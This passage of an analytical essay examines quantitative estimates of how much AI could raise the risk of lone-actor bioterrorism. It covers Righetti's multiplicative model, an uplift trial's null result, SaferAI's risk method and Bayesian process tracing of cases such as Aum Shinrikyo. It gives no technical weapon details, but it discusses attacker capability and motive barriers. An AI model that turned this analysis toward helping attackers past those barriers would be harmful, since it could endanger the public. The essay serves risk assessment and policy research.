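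Operational success covers what a laboratory trial leaves out, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. Righetti compares it with other crimes, whose success rates range from 6% for plots to kill or injure American presidents to 78% for sophisticated heists. He also uses the 20% from START's database, although that figure is for attacks, not weapons obtained. None of these crimes is much like the one he is modelling, so choosing among them is largely a matter of judgment.

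The chance that a release causes an epidemic is the hardest term for an outsider to check. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that known viruses include a suitable one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. That is a good reason, but it means readers have to take the number on trust.

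Survey respondents split into two groups over whether any suitable virus is known, so the 40% for this factor is a compromise that few of them may hold. His other two factors imply a 40% chance of an epidemic if such a virus certainly exists, and the chance is zero if none does.

### Multiplying the central estimates

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
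| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could attack | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Attempts per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.00585 | 0.00156 | 0.00026 |

The expected releases add up to 0.00767 a year. Multiplying by the 20% chance that a release causes an epidemic gives 0.00153, or about 0.15% a year, which is one epidemic every 650 years. Righetti also ran a simulation that drew each term at random from its range 100,000 times. The median was also 0.15%, and the 90% range was 0.02% to 1.4%.

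People with doctorates make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for 76% of the risk, so the estimate depends on the 20% chance of laboratory success assumed for them. Using the survey's 11% instead would lower the yearly chance to 0.10%, and using 65%, the middle of the 2024 report's range, would raise it to 0.42%.

Righetti's summary table mislabels the operational percentages as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". He uses them as the share who get through. Taking the label literally hardly changes the result without AI (0.16%), because the errors for the different groups offset each other, but it more than doubles the result of the AI scenario below, to 2.7%. His text also says he settled on 50% for people without doctorates, but his tables use 26%. With 50%, the AI scenario would come to 2.0%.

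### The AI scenario

In his main scenario, Righetti assumes two randomized trial results and no new safeguards. In one trial, AI enables an additional 10% of STEM graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. In the other, AI helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 40% | 11% | 1% |
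| People who could attack | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Attempts per million a year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

The total is 0.0564 releases a year, and 20% of that is 1.1%. The simulation gives 1.05%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 12.75%. The number of people who could attack rises more than elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely try.

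The laboratory trial in the scenario would measure only one of the changes that produce this increase. Righetti also assumes that AI helps the other groups and that more people try when their odds of success improve. Adding his assumptions one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Assumption added | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.15% |
| Laboratory success of STEM graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
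| Laboratory success of PhDs doubles | 0.58% |
| Laboratory success of others rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Attempt rates of everyone without a doctorate double | 1.13% |

The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase, and the doubling of attempt rates for almost half. These shares depend on the order in which the changes are applied. Doubling attempt rates first would have added only 0.04 percentage points, because extra attempts add far more risk once AI has made them more likely to succeed. But no laboratory trial could show whether attempts would double, stay the same or increase tenfold.

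Righetti may also overestimate what the trial result would mean for real attackers. Volunteers in the trial have agreed to stay for three months, but he expects only 32% of attackers to last that long. A gain of ten percentage points among those who stay would add 3.2 points to the success rate of all STEM graduates who start, raising it to about 4% instead of 11%. The estimate for the AI scenario would be 0.7%. But attackers who are making progress might persist longer, which would raise that estimate.

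### Which terms drive the result

The model multiplies its terms, so doubling any term for everyone doubles the answer, and the terms with the widest plausible ranges matter most. For people with doctorates, Righetti's 90% range for the attempt rate is 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. His ranges for the number of such people and for their laboratory success each span a factor of ten, and the other terms in the yearly probability each span a factor of four or less. The attempt rate accounts for about 60% of the variance in the logarithm of this group's yearly probability.

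The next table varies the attempt rates and leaves everything else alone.

| Attempt rate | Without AI | AI scenario | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central estimates | 0.15% | 1.1% | 7 times |
| Everyone's ten times higher | 1.5% | 11% | 7 times |
| Everyone's ten times lower | 0.015% | 0.11% | 7 times |
| Only PhDs' ten times higher | 1.2% | 3.2% | 3 times |
| Only PhDs' ten times lower | 0.05% | 0.9% | 19 times |
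| Only STEM graduates' ten times higher | 0.43% | 7.3% | 17 times |

An error that affects everyone's attempt rate equally changes the size of the risk but not the factor by which AI multiplies it, while an error about one group changes both. If biologists with doctorates are more dangerous than Righetti thinks, the risk without AI is already higher and AI adds proportionally less. If they are less dangerous, almost all of the risk in the AI scenario comes from people newly enabled by AI.

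Righetti's sensitivity tests also show how the terms reinforce each other. Raising the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million alone leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both takes expected deaths above 100,000.

### Expected deaths

Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people on average, a figure he bases on natural epidemics. Multiplying this figure by his central probabilities gives about 3,800 deaths a year without AI and 28,000 in the AI scenario. He instead reports the medians of his simulation, which are 2,000 and 14,000.

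An expected number of deaths is an average, though, and a few very bad outcomes can raise it far above the median. His 90% ranges are 146 to 35,000 deaths without AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the results are roughly log-normal, the averages are about four times the medians, or 8,000 and 58,000. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 he reports. An official weighing the cost of a safeguard should use the average, even though it depends heavily on the least certain part of the range.

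### Eleven reviewers

Righetti paid six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to go through the model in March and April 2025 and enter their own estimates. The experts included Kathleen Vogel, so at least one scholar known for case studies was willing to put probabilities on the model's steps.

| Median estimate | Righetti | Eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without AI | 0.15% | 0.1% |
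| Yearly chance in the AI scenario | 1.05% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year without AI | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year in the AI scenario | 14,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasons before giving their own, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Individual answers also varied so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same term didn't overlap.

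Their disagreements with Righetti are more informative. The median expert thought the AI scenario would increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, less than half the proportional increase he expected. One reviewer pointed out that equipment and materials would still cost money no matter how good the advice was, and three declined to raise the attempt rate because they thought doing so was too speculative. Both groups also expected a trained biologist's release to be more likely to cause an epidemic than a novice's, while Righetti uses a 20% probability for everyone. If they are right, his model exaggerates the effect of helping novices.

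Righetti concludes on GovAI's web page for the report that the yearly chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, and that this would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year. These percentages are the same as the reviewers' medians. People who quote different figures for his AI scenario may have read different summaries.

### Terms that depend on each other

People who succeed at the laboratory work are probably also better than average at the other steps, so multiplying average success rates would make the total too low, as it can in an event tree. Righetti therefore set the probability of operational success higher than he would expect for ordinary novices. One reviewer found laboratory and operational success "too intertwined" to estimate this way.

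AI complicates this adjustment. People who succeed in the laboratory only because a chatbot coached them are less exceptional than those who would have succeeded alone. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning makes up for the difference, so he leaves the rate of operational success unchanged. If AI gave no such help and only 10% of the newly capable people without doctorates succeeded operationally, the estimate for the AI scenario would be 0.6% instead of 1.1%.

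Errors in the estimates for different groups can also be related. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of a release by someone with a doctorate is 0.02% to 6%, a factor of 300. For all three groups together it is 0.1% to 8%, a factor of only 80. The factor would be expected to shrink if the simulation draws each group's numbers independently, because an overestimate for one group would often offset an underestimate for another. But a mistake about how many people want to start an epidemic would probably affect all three groups in the same direction. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the bottom of the combined range would fall to about 0.02%, while the top would barely change. The simulation may therefore give too little weight to very low estimates of the total risk.

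### What the 2026 trial implies

The Active Site trial comes close to testing the laboratory condition of the AI scenario, though its participants had eight weeks instead of three months and did the core tasks separately. Of those with LLMs, 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. A gain of ten points is outside that interval, so mid-2025 models probably did not meet Righetti's condition.

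A smaller benefit remains possible, since the trial's credible interval for the core tasks extended to a 2.35-fold increase in success. Applying that increase to everyone without a doctorate raises the model's yearly chance only from 0.15% to 0.20%, because it is well below the elevenfold increase among STEM graduates that Righetti's scenario needs.

The internet-only group's 6.6% success rate is well above the 1% that Righetti assumes for STEM graduates without AI. The trial was easier than a real attempt, so 6.6% is probably too high for the model, but using it would raise the yearly chance without AI to 0.33%. The trial can be read as reassuring about AI, but it also raises the possibility that novices were already more capable than Righetti assumed.

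The null result doesn't refute his estimate for the AI scenario, which says what would follow if a model met the conditions. It lowers the probability that the models of 2025 met them. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that today's much newer models do can combine the two cases:

(0.8 × 0.15%) + (0.2 × 1.1%) = 0.34% a year.

Repeating the trial with current models would change the 20% but have little effect on the 1.1%, because most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from motive and from whether a released virus would spread.

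### SaferAI's method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more general procedure, which the AI risk organization SaferAI developed and tested mainly on cyberattacks. Analysts choose a set of scenarios, break each one into measurable parts and estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how each part would change if an AI system reached a given score on a test, and combine the answers in a simulation. The aim is to support statements such as "if a model scores above a certain level, the expected damage is 90% likely to exceed $1 billion a year."

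The calculation resembles Righetti's, but it separates the number of attackers from the number of attacks each one makes. This matters when modeling criminals who attack hundreds of companies, and it would prevent the mistake of treating a single group's 22 recorded plots as 22 groups. The experts follow a version of the Delphi method and give a range as well as a best guess for each part of the calculation. SaferAI also uses LLMs to make estimates, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. This saves time, but an LLM trained on the same papers the experts have read doesn't provide independent evidence.

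Murray and some of the same colleagues had earlier tried linking test scores to risk using Cybench, a set of hacking problems. They asked experts how much a model with a given score could help an attacker, and used the answers to convert scores directly into risk estimates. A company could use this method to update its risk estimate on the day it tests a new model, whereas Righetti's conditions require a trial that takes months.

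The conversion would be much less reliable for biology, because a written virology question doesn't test laboratory work in the way that a hacking problem tests a small part of real hacking. If experts had converted o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test into an estimate of laboratory success before the Active Site trial, they would probably have overestimated the model's effect, as did most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed. Companies could still use the method for biology if they replaced written tests with results from laboratory trials, but it would be much slower.

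Murray and colleagues also recommend modelling enough scenarios to represent a whole area of risk, but Righetti models only lone actors who start epidemics. His total leaves out states, non-contagious agents and larger groups, including Aum Shinrikyo. In one variation, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because he increases the average toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

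Because of these omissions, Righetti suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems with these abilities. But his estimate for lone actors may be too high, in which case the result might not be a lower bound. His range for that estimate in the AI scenario starts at 0.15%, about a seventh of the central figure.

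## Bayesian process tracing of case evidence

Righetti's model uses case studies mainly to estimate how long attackers keep trying. But most case studies are about why an attempt failed, and his formula has no term for the reasons for failure. Political scientists test such explanations by process tracing, and some have restated the method using probability. With that version, analysts can use findings about a cult or a weapons program to update a numerical estimate of how much AI would add to the risk.

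### Four tests of an explanation

Process tracing means testing rival explanations of a single case against detailed evidence from within it. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) teaches it with a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. The researcher, like the detective, works out what each explanation predicts and then looks for clues that fit one better than the others.

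Collier describes four tests, which differ in how much an explanation gains by passing and loses by failing.

A straw-in-the-wind test only slightly changes how likely a hypothesis is. The 1977 influenza mostly affected people of military age, which fits a deliberate release a little better than an accident but proves neither.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, though passing doesn't prove it. Curveball's story of a fatal accident in Iraq failed one, because he was abroad at the time.

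Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing it only slightly weakens the explanation. Yeltsin's admission that the Soviet Union had a secret weapons program was a smoking gun, whereas another denial would have given the Americans almost no evidence either way.

A doubly decisive test supports one explanation and eliminates its rivals. The map of anthrax victims at Sverdlovsk was nearly doubly decisive because it fitted a leak from the military facility but not contaminated meat.

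Collier warns against applying the four labels rigidly, because the same clue can be a different test depending on what the researcher already knows. A 2019 addendum recommends using his article together with newer Bayesian work, which replaces the four labels with a continuous scale.

### The tests as likelihood ratios

On the Bayesian view, a clue's strength is its likelihood ratio, or how much more probable it is under one explanation than another. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

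posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are what the analyst believed before seeing the clue, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The table applies the rule to an explanation that starts at 50%, using illustrative probabilities.

| Test | Chance of the clue if the explanation is true | If it is false | Belief if the clue is found | Belief if it is missing |
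|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Early accounts of process tracing treated some of these probabilities as certainties, which historical evidence rarely justifies. In the supplementary materials to *Mixing Methods*, Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs show that a strict hoop test requires the clue to always appear if the explanation is true, and a strict smoking-gun test requires it to never appear if the explanation is false.

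The political scientist Andrew Bennett illustrated a smoking gun with a clue that has a 20% chance of appearing if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so finding the clue raises the probability of an explanation from 40% (odds of 2 to 3) to 73% (odds of 8 to 3). Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider a ratio of 4 too weak to count as a smoking gun and suggest calling evidence decisive when the ratio is around 1,000.

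An explanation that starts out improbable can remain improbable even after a strong clue supports it. Humphreys and Jacobs point out that if nearly everyone under observation is innocent, most of the people seen holding smoking guns will be innocent too. Similarly, suppose that one in 100,000 accounts in an AI company's logs belongs to a would-be attacker, and that a certain pattern of questions is 1,000 times as common among attackers as among other users. About 99% of the accounts that show the pattern would still belong to harmless people.

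The likelihood ratio also depends on the rival explanation used for comparison. Fairfield and Charman studied why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax break for the rich in 2005. Officials said that the government had considered ending it several times before but had always given up because of the right's resistance. Fairfield and Charman judged this account 1,000 times as probable if a campaign argument about inequality had changed the right's position as if Chile's consensual institutions were responsible, because those institutions were already in place when the right resisted earlier. The ratio was only 2 when they compared the inequality argument with a third explanation, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

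Analysts should compare an explanation with specific rivals. "Aum failed because biology is hard" can't be tested against "biology is not hard", because Aum could have failed for many other reasons, such as a poor choice of specialist or an erratic leader.

For testimony, Fairfield and Charman define the evidence as the fact that a witness said something. An analyst then asks how likely the witness would be to say it if it were false. Curveball had a good reason to describe mobile laboratories whether or not they existed, so the likelihood ratio for his statement should have been not far above 1.

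### An illustrative example

Suppose there are three possible answers to the question of what mainly prevents AI-enabled bioterrorism:

- **A:** attackers lack know-how that text can teach.
- **B:** they lack hands-on and organizational skill.
- **C:** hardly anyone has the motive.

An analyst starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third, then considers two pieces of evidence: Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons and the null result of the 2026 Active Site trial. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

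| | A | B | C | Expected effect of strong AI on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.3 times |
| *Chance of Aum's failure* | *0.6* | *0.6* | *0.2* | |
| Probability after Aum | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 3.9 times |
| *Chance of the trial's null result* | *0.3* | *0.8* | *0.5* | |
| Probability after both | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 2.8 times |

Aum had the motive, so if motive were the main barrier (C), the cult would probably have succeeded. Its failure is therefore three times as probable under A or B as under C. Failure still has some probability under C, because Aum was incompetent enough to fail even at an easier task. The probability of failure under A and B is well below 1, because the three answers concern attackers in general and Aum may have been unusual.

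Multiplying the starting odds of 1:1:1 by 0.6:0.6:0.2 gives 3:3:1, or 43%, 43% and 14%. The trial's null result is less likely if text could teach the missing skill (0.3) than if it could not (0.8). The trial did not test motive, so the probability under C is between these two, at 0.5. Multiplying 3:3:1 by 0.3:0.8:0.5 gives 0.9:2.4:0.5, or 24%, 63% and 13%.

The last column assumes that a strong AI system would multiply the risk by 7 under A and by 1.5 under B or C. After Aum, for example, the expected multiplier is

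(0.43 × 7) + (0.57 × 1.5) = 3.9.

Averaging the multipliers like this also assumes that the risk without AI is the same under all three answers.

Aum's failure raises the estimated effect of AI from 3.3 to 3.9, although people usually cite it as reassurance. It shows that a rich and determined group lacked skill, which makes it less likely that motive is the only thing protecting us. It doesn't show which kind of skill the group lacked, but AI could supply it if it was a kind that text can teach.

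A case that identifies the missing skill can have the opposite effect. At Stepnogorsk, written instructions weren't enough, and some of the weapon's designers had to come and help. Suppose the probability of this outcome is 0.3 under A, 0.6 under B and 0.45 under C. The probability under A isn't very low, because the designers may have brought details they could have written down but hadn't. Adding Stepnogorsk after Aum lowers the expected multiplier from 3.9 to 3.1, and adding the trial as well lowers it to 2.3.

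Case studies showing that a lack of skill was the barrier can make AI look more dangerous, unless they also show that AI can't supply that kind of skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on the second point.

### A skeptic and a worrier

People who agree on the facts can still assign different likelihoods. A skeptic might say that Aum's educated members could have learned anything in print, so their failure would be surprising under A. A worrier might reply that the head of the biological program had trained on viruses while the program used bacteria, and that he needed a good adviser. The worrier might also think that the models in the trial gave advice too poor to show what people can learn from text.

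| | Skeptic (A, B, C) | Worrier (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Aum's failure | 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Chance of the trial's null result | 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Probabilities after both | 0.07, 0.82, 0.11 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.12 |
| Expected multiplier after Aum | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Expected multiplier after both | 1.9 | 4.1 |

Both started at 3.3. The evidence lowers the skeptic's estimate and raises the worrier's, even though the trial by itself lowers both.

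Fairfield and Charman think explicit Bayesian analysis is especially useful for locating disagreements like this one. If the skeptic accepted the worrier's view of Aum but nothing else, the skeptic's multiplier would rise from 1.9 to 2.7. Accepting only the worrier's view of the trial would raise it to 2.6. The two disagreements matter about equally, so the skeptic and the worrier would have to discuss both.

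The assumed effect of AI under A matters even more. If it were 20 instead of 7, the original estimate after both clues would be 5.9 instead of 2.8. Neither the Aum case nor the trial tests that assumption.

Fairfield and Charman also recommend asking how strongly a reader would have to disagree initially to remain unconvinced. In their Chilean case, the reader would need an extremely strong prior against their explanation or a much lower opinion of the evidence. The evidence here is far weaker. With the original likelihoods, a reader who initially gave A a 62% probability and split the rest equally between B and C would still give A 50% after both clues.

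### Are the likelihoods just invented?

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how likely Aum would be to fail if each answer were true. Fairfield and Charman concede that numbers may give a vague judgment false precision. They also warn that when clues conflict, small changes in the probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

An analyst only has to know how much more probable Aum's failure was under one answer than another, though, which makes the task somewhat easier. Chances of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.02 would give the same result as 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, because the ratios are the same.

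Nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, four of them in the LLM group. Given nine finishers, the chance of exactly that split is about 25% if LLMs make no difference, 11% if they double the odds of finishing, and 4% if they triple them. The result is about 2.4 times as probable if LLMs have no effect as if they double the odds, and about six times as probable as if they triple them.

In the original example, the null result is 2.7 times as probable under B as under A. That ratio and the skeptic's ratio of 4.5 are both within that range. The worrier's ratio of 1.3 is below it, so the worrier has to argue that A would have produced less than a doubling with mid-2025 models. The later finding that bad advice misled some participants gives that argument some support.

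No similar calculation is possible for Aum because there are too few comparable groups to show how often they fail, so its likelihoods remain a judgment about one cult. But a scholar who says Aum's failure shows that AI won't help terrorists is making the same judgment without stating it. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022), a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, quotes Humphreys's similar point that Bayesian analysis exposes judgments researchers had to make anyway.

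*Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs 2015) offers a partial solution, which is to combine clues from within cases with statistical comparisons across cases. The analyst uses the data to update beliefs about both the explanation and how informative each clue is. This works best with many cases, and there are few cases of bioterrorism to study.

### Overlapping clues

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if each one is conditional on the evidence already used. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues lowered their median estimate of the risk. An analyst who treated their new estimate as separate evidence would count the trial twice. In the original example, entering the null result twice would lower the multiplier from 2.8 to 2.1 without any new evidence.

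A second study of the same trial can still add information. Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice caused some apparent failures of technique. Suppose that, given the null result, this finding has a probability of 0.5 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.4 under C. The multiplier then rises from 2.8 back to 3.3.

Case studies also overlap. Several weapons programs failed partly because secrecy kept colleagues from sharing what they knew. Once an analyst has learned this from one program, finding it in another is less surprising and should change the estimate less. Fairfield and Charman admit that such connections can be too complicated to handle carefully, and advise analysts to do the best they can. Treating similar cases as one piece of evidence is crude, but better than treating them as independent.

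### Answers left out

The three hypotheses in the example may not be the right ones. Bleek thinks Aum faced several barriers, each enough to stop it, so a "main" barrier may not exist. Fairfield and Charman solve this by making each combination of barriers a separate hypothesis. The analyst then has to start again with new prior probabilities.

The analyst could add a fourth answer, D, that attackers seriously lack both kinds of skill. If only one in seven attackers can acquire the teachable know-how, an AI system that gives it to all of them multiplies the number of successes by seven, no matter how few also have the hands-on skill. AI could therefore have as large an effect under D as under A.

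If each of the four answers starts at 25%, and Aum's failure has a probability of 0.8 and the null result a probability of 0.6 under D, the two pieces of evidence raise the expected multiplier from 4.3 to 4.4. With three answers, the same evidence lowered it from 3.3 to 2.8. Adding the missing answer changes the result more than the worrier's likelihoods did, and no amount of care with the original three answers would have revealed that one was missing.

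This is the most serious weakness of the example, but a narrative can have it too. A historian who asks only whether Aum lacked information or hands-on skill also leaves out the possibility that it lacked both. The explicit version at least lists the answers it considers, so a critic can see what is missing.

### Zaks's critique

In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) examines several claims that supporters make for Bayesian process tracing, including that the order of the evidence doesn't matter and that the method prevents confirmation bias. She finds it a useful framework for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, but concludes that it currently introduces more bias than it corrects. She also counts the time spent learning it as a drawback. A published reply, *Understanding Bayesianism*, is much more positive about what the method can do for qualitative research.

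The method's supporters are right that, mathematically, the order of the evidence does not affect the result. Starting with the trial lowers the multiplier from 3.3 to 2.5, and adding Aum then raises it to 2.8, the same result as before. But people choose the likelihoods, and someone who has just read about Aum's failures may judge the trial differently from someone who reads about the trial first. Fairfield and Charman treat any difference between the two orders as a sign of a mistake, so an analyst can check for mistakes by working through the evidence in both orders.

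Zaks's criticism about confirmation bias is stronger. The skeptic and the worrier could each have chosen likelihoods that gave the answer they wanted, and nothing in the arithmetic would have prevented it. Having to consider every rival hypothesis makes it harder to do this by accident, but it doesn't hinder someone who does it deliberately.

The method is also hard to learn and laborious to apply. Fairfield and Charman report that a day or two of intensive workshops isn't enough to teach it, and that reasoning may get worse before it gets better. Their appendix on the Chilean case is longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. A historian of five weapons programs could hardly analyze every piece of evidence this way, so it makes more sense to use the method only for the two or three findings on which an estimate of AI's effect depends.

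Analysts can reduce confirmation bias by writing down their likelihoods before they see the evidence. They can't do this for Aum, because the outcome is already known, but they can for a trial whose results aren't out, such as Active Site's planned follow-up. Suppose an analyst decides in advance that a large benefit from newer models has a probability of 0.7 under A, 0.1 under B and 0.4 under C. A large benefit would then raise the multiplier from the original estimate of 2.8 to 4.7, and any other result would lower it to 2.0. If a skeptic and a worrier both published such numbers beforehand, each would find it much harder to claim afterwards that the trial had confirmed their existing view.
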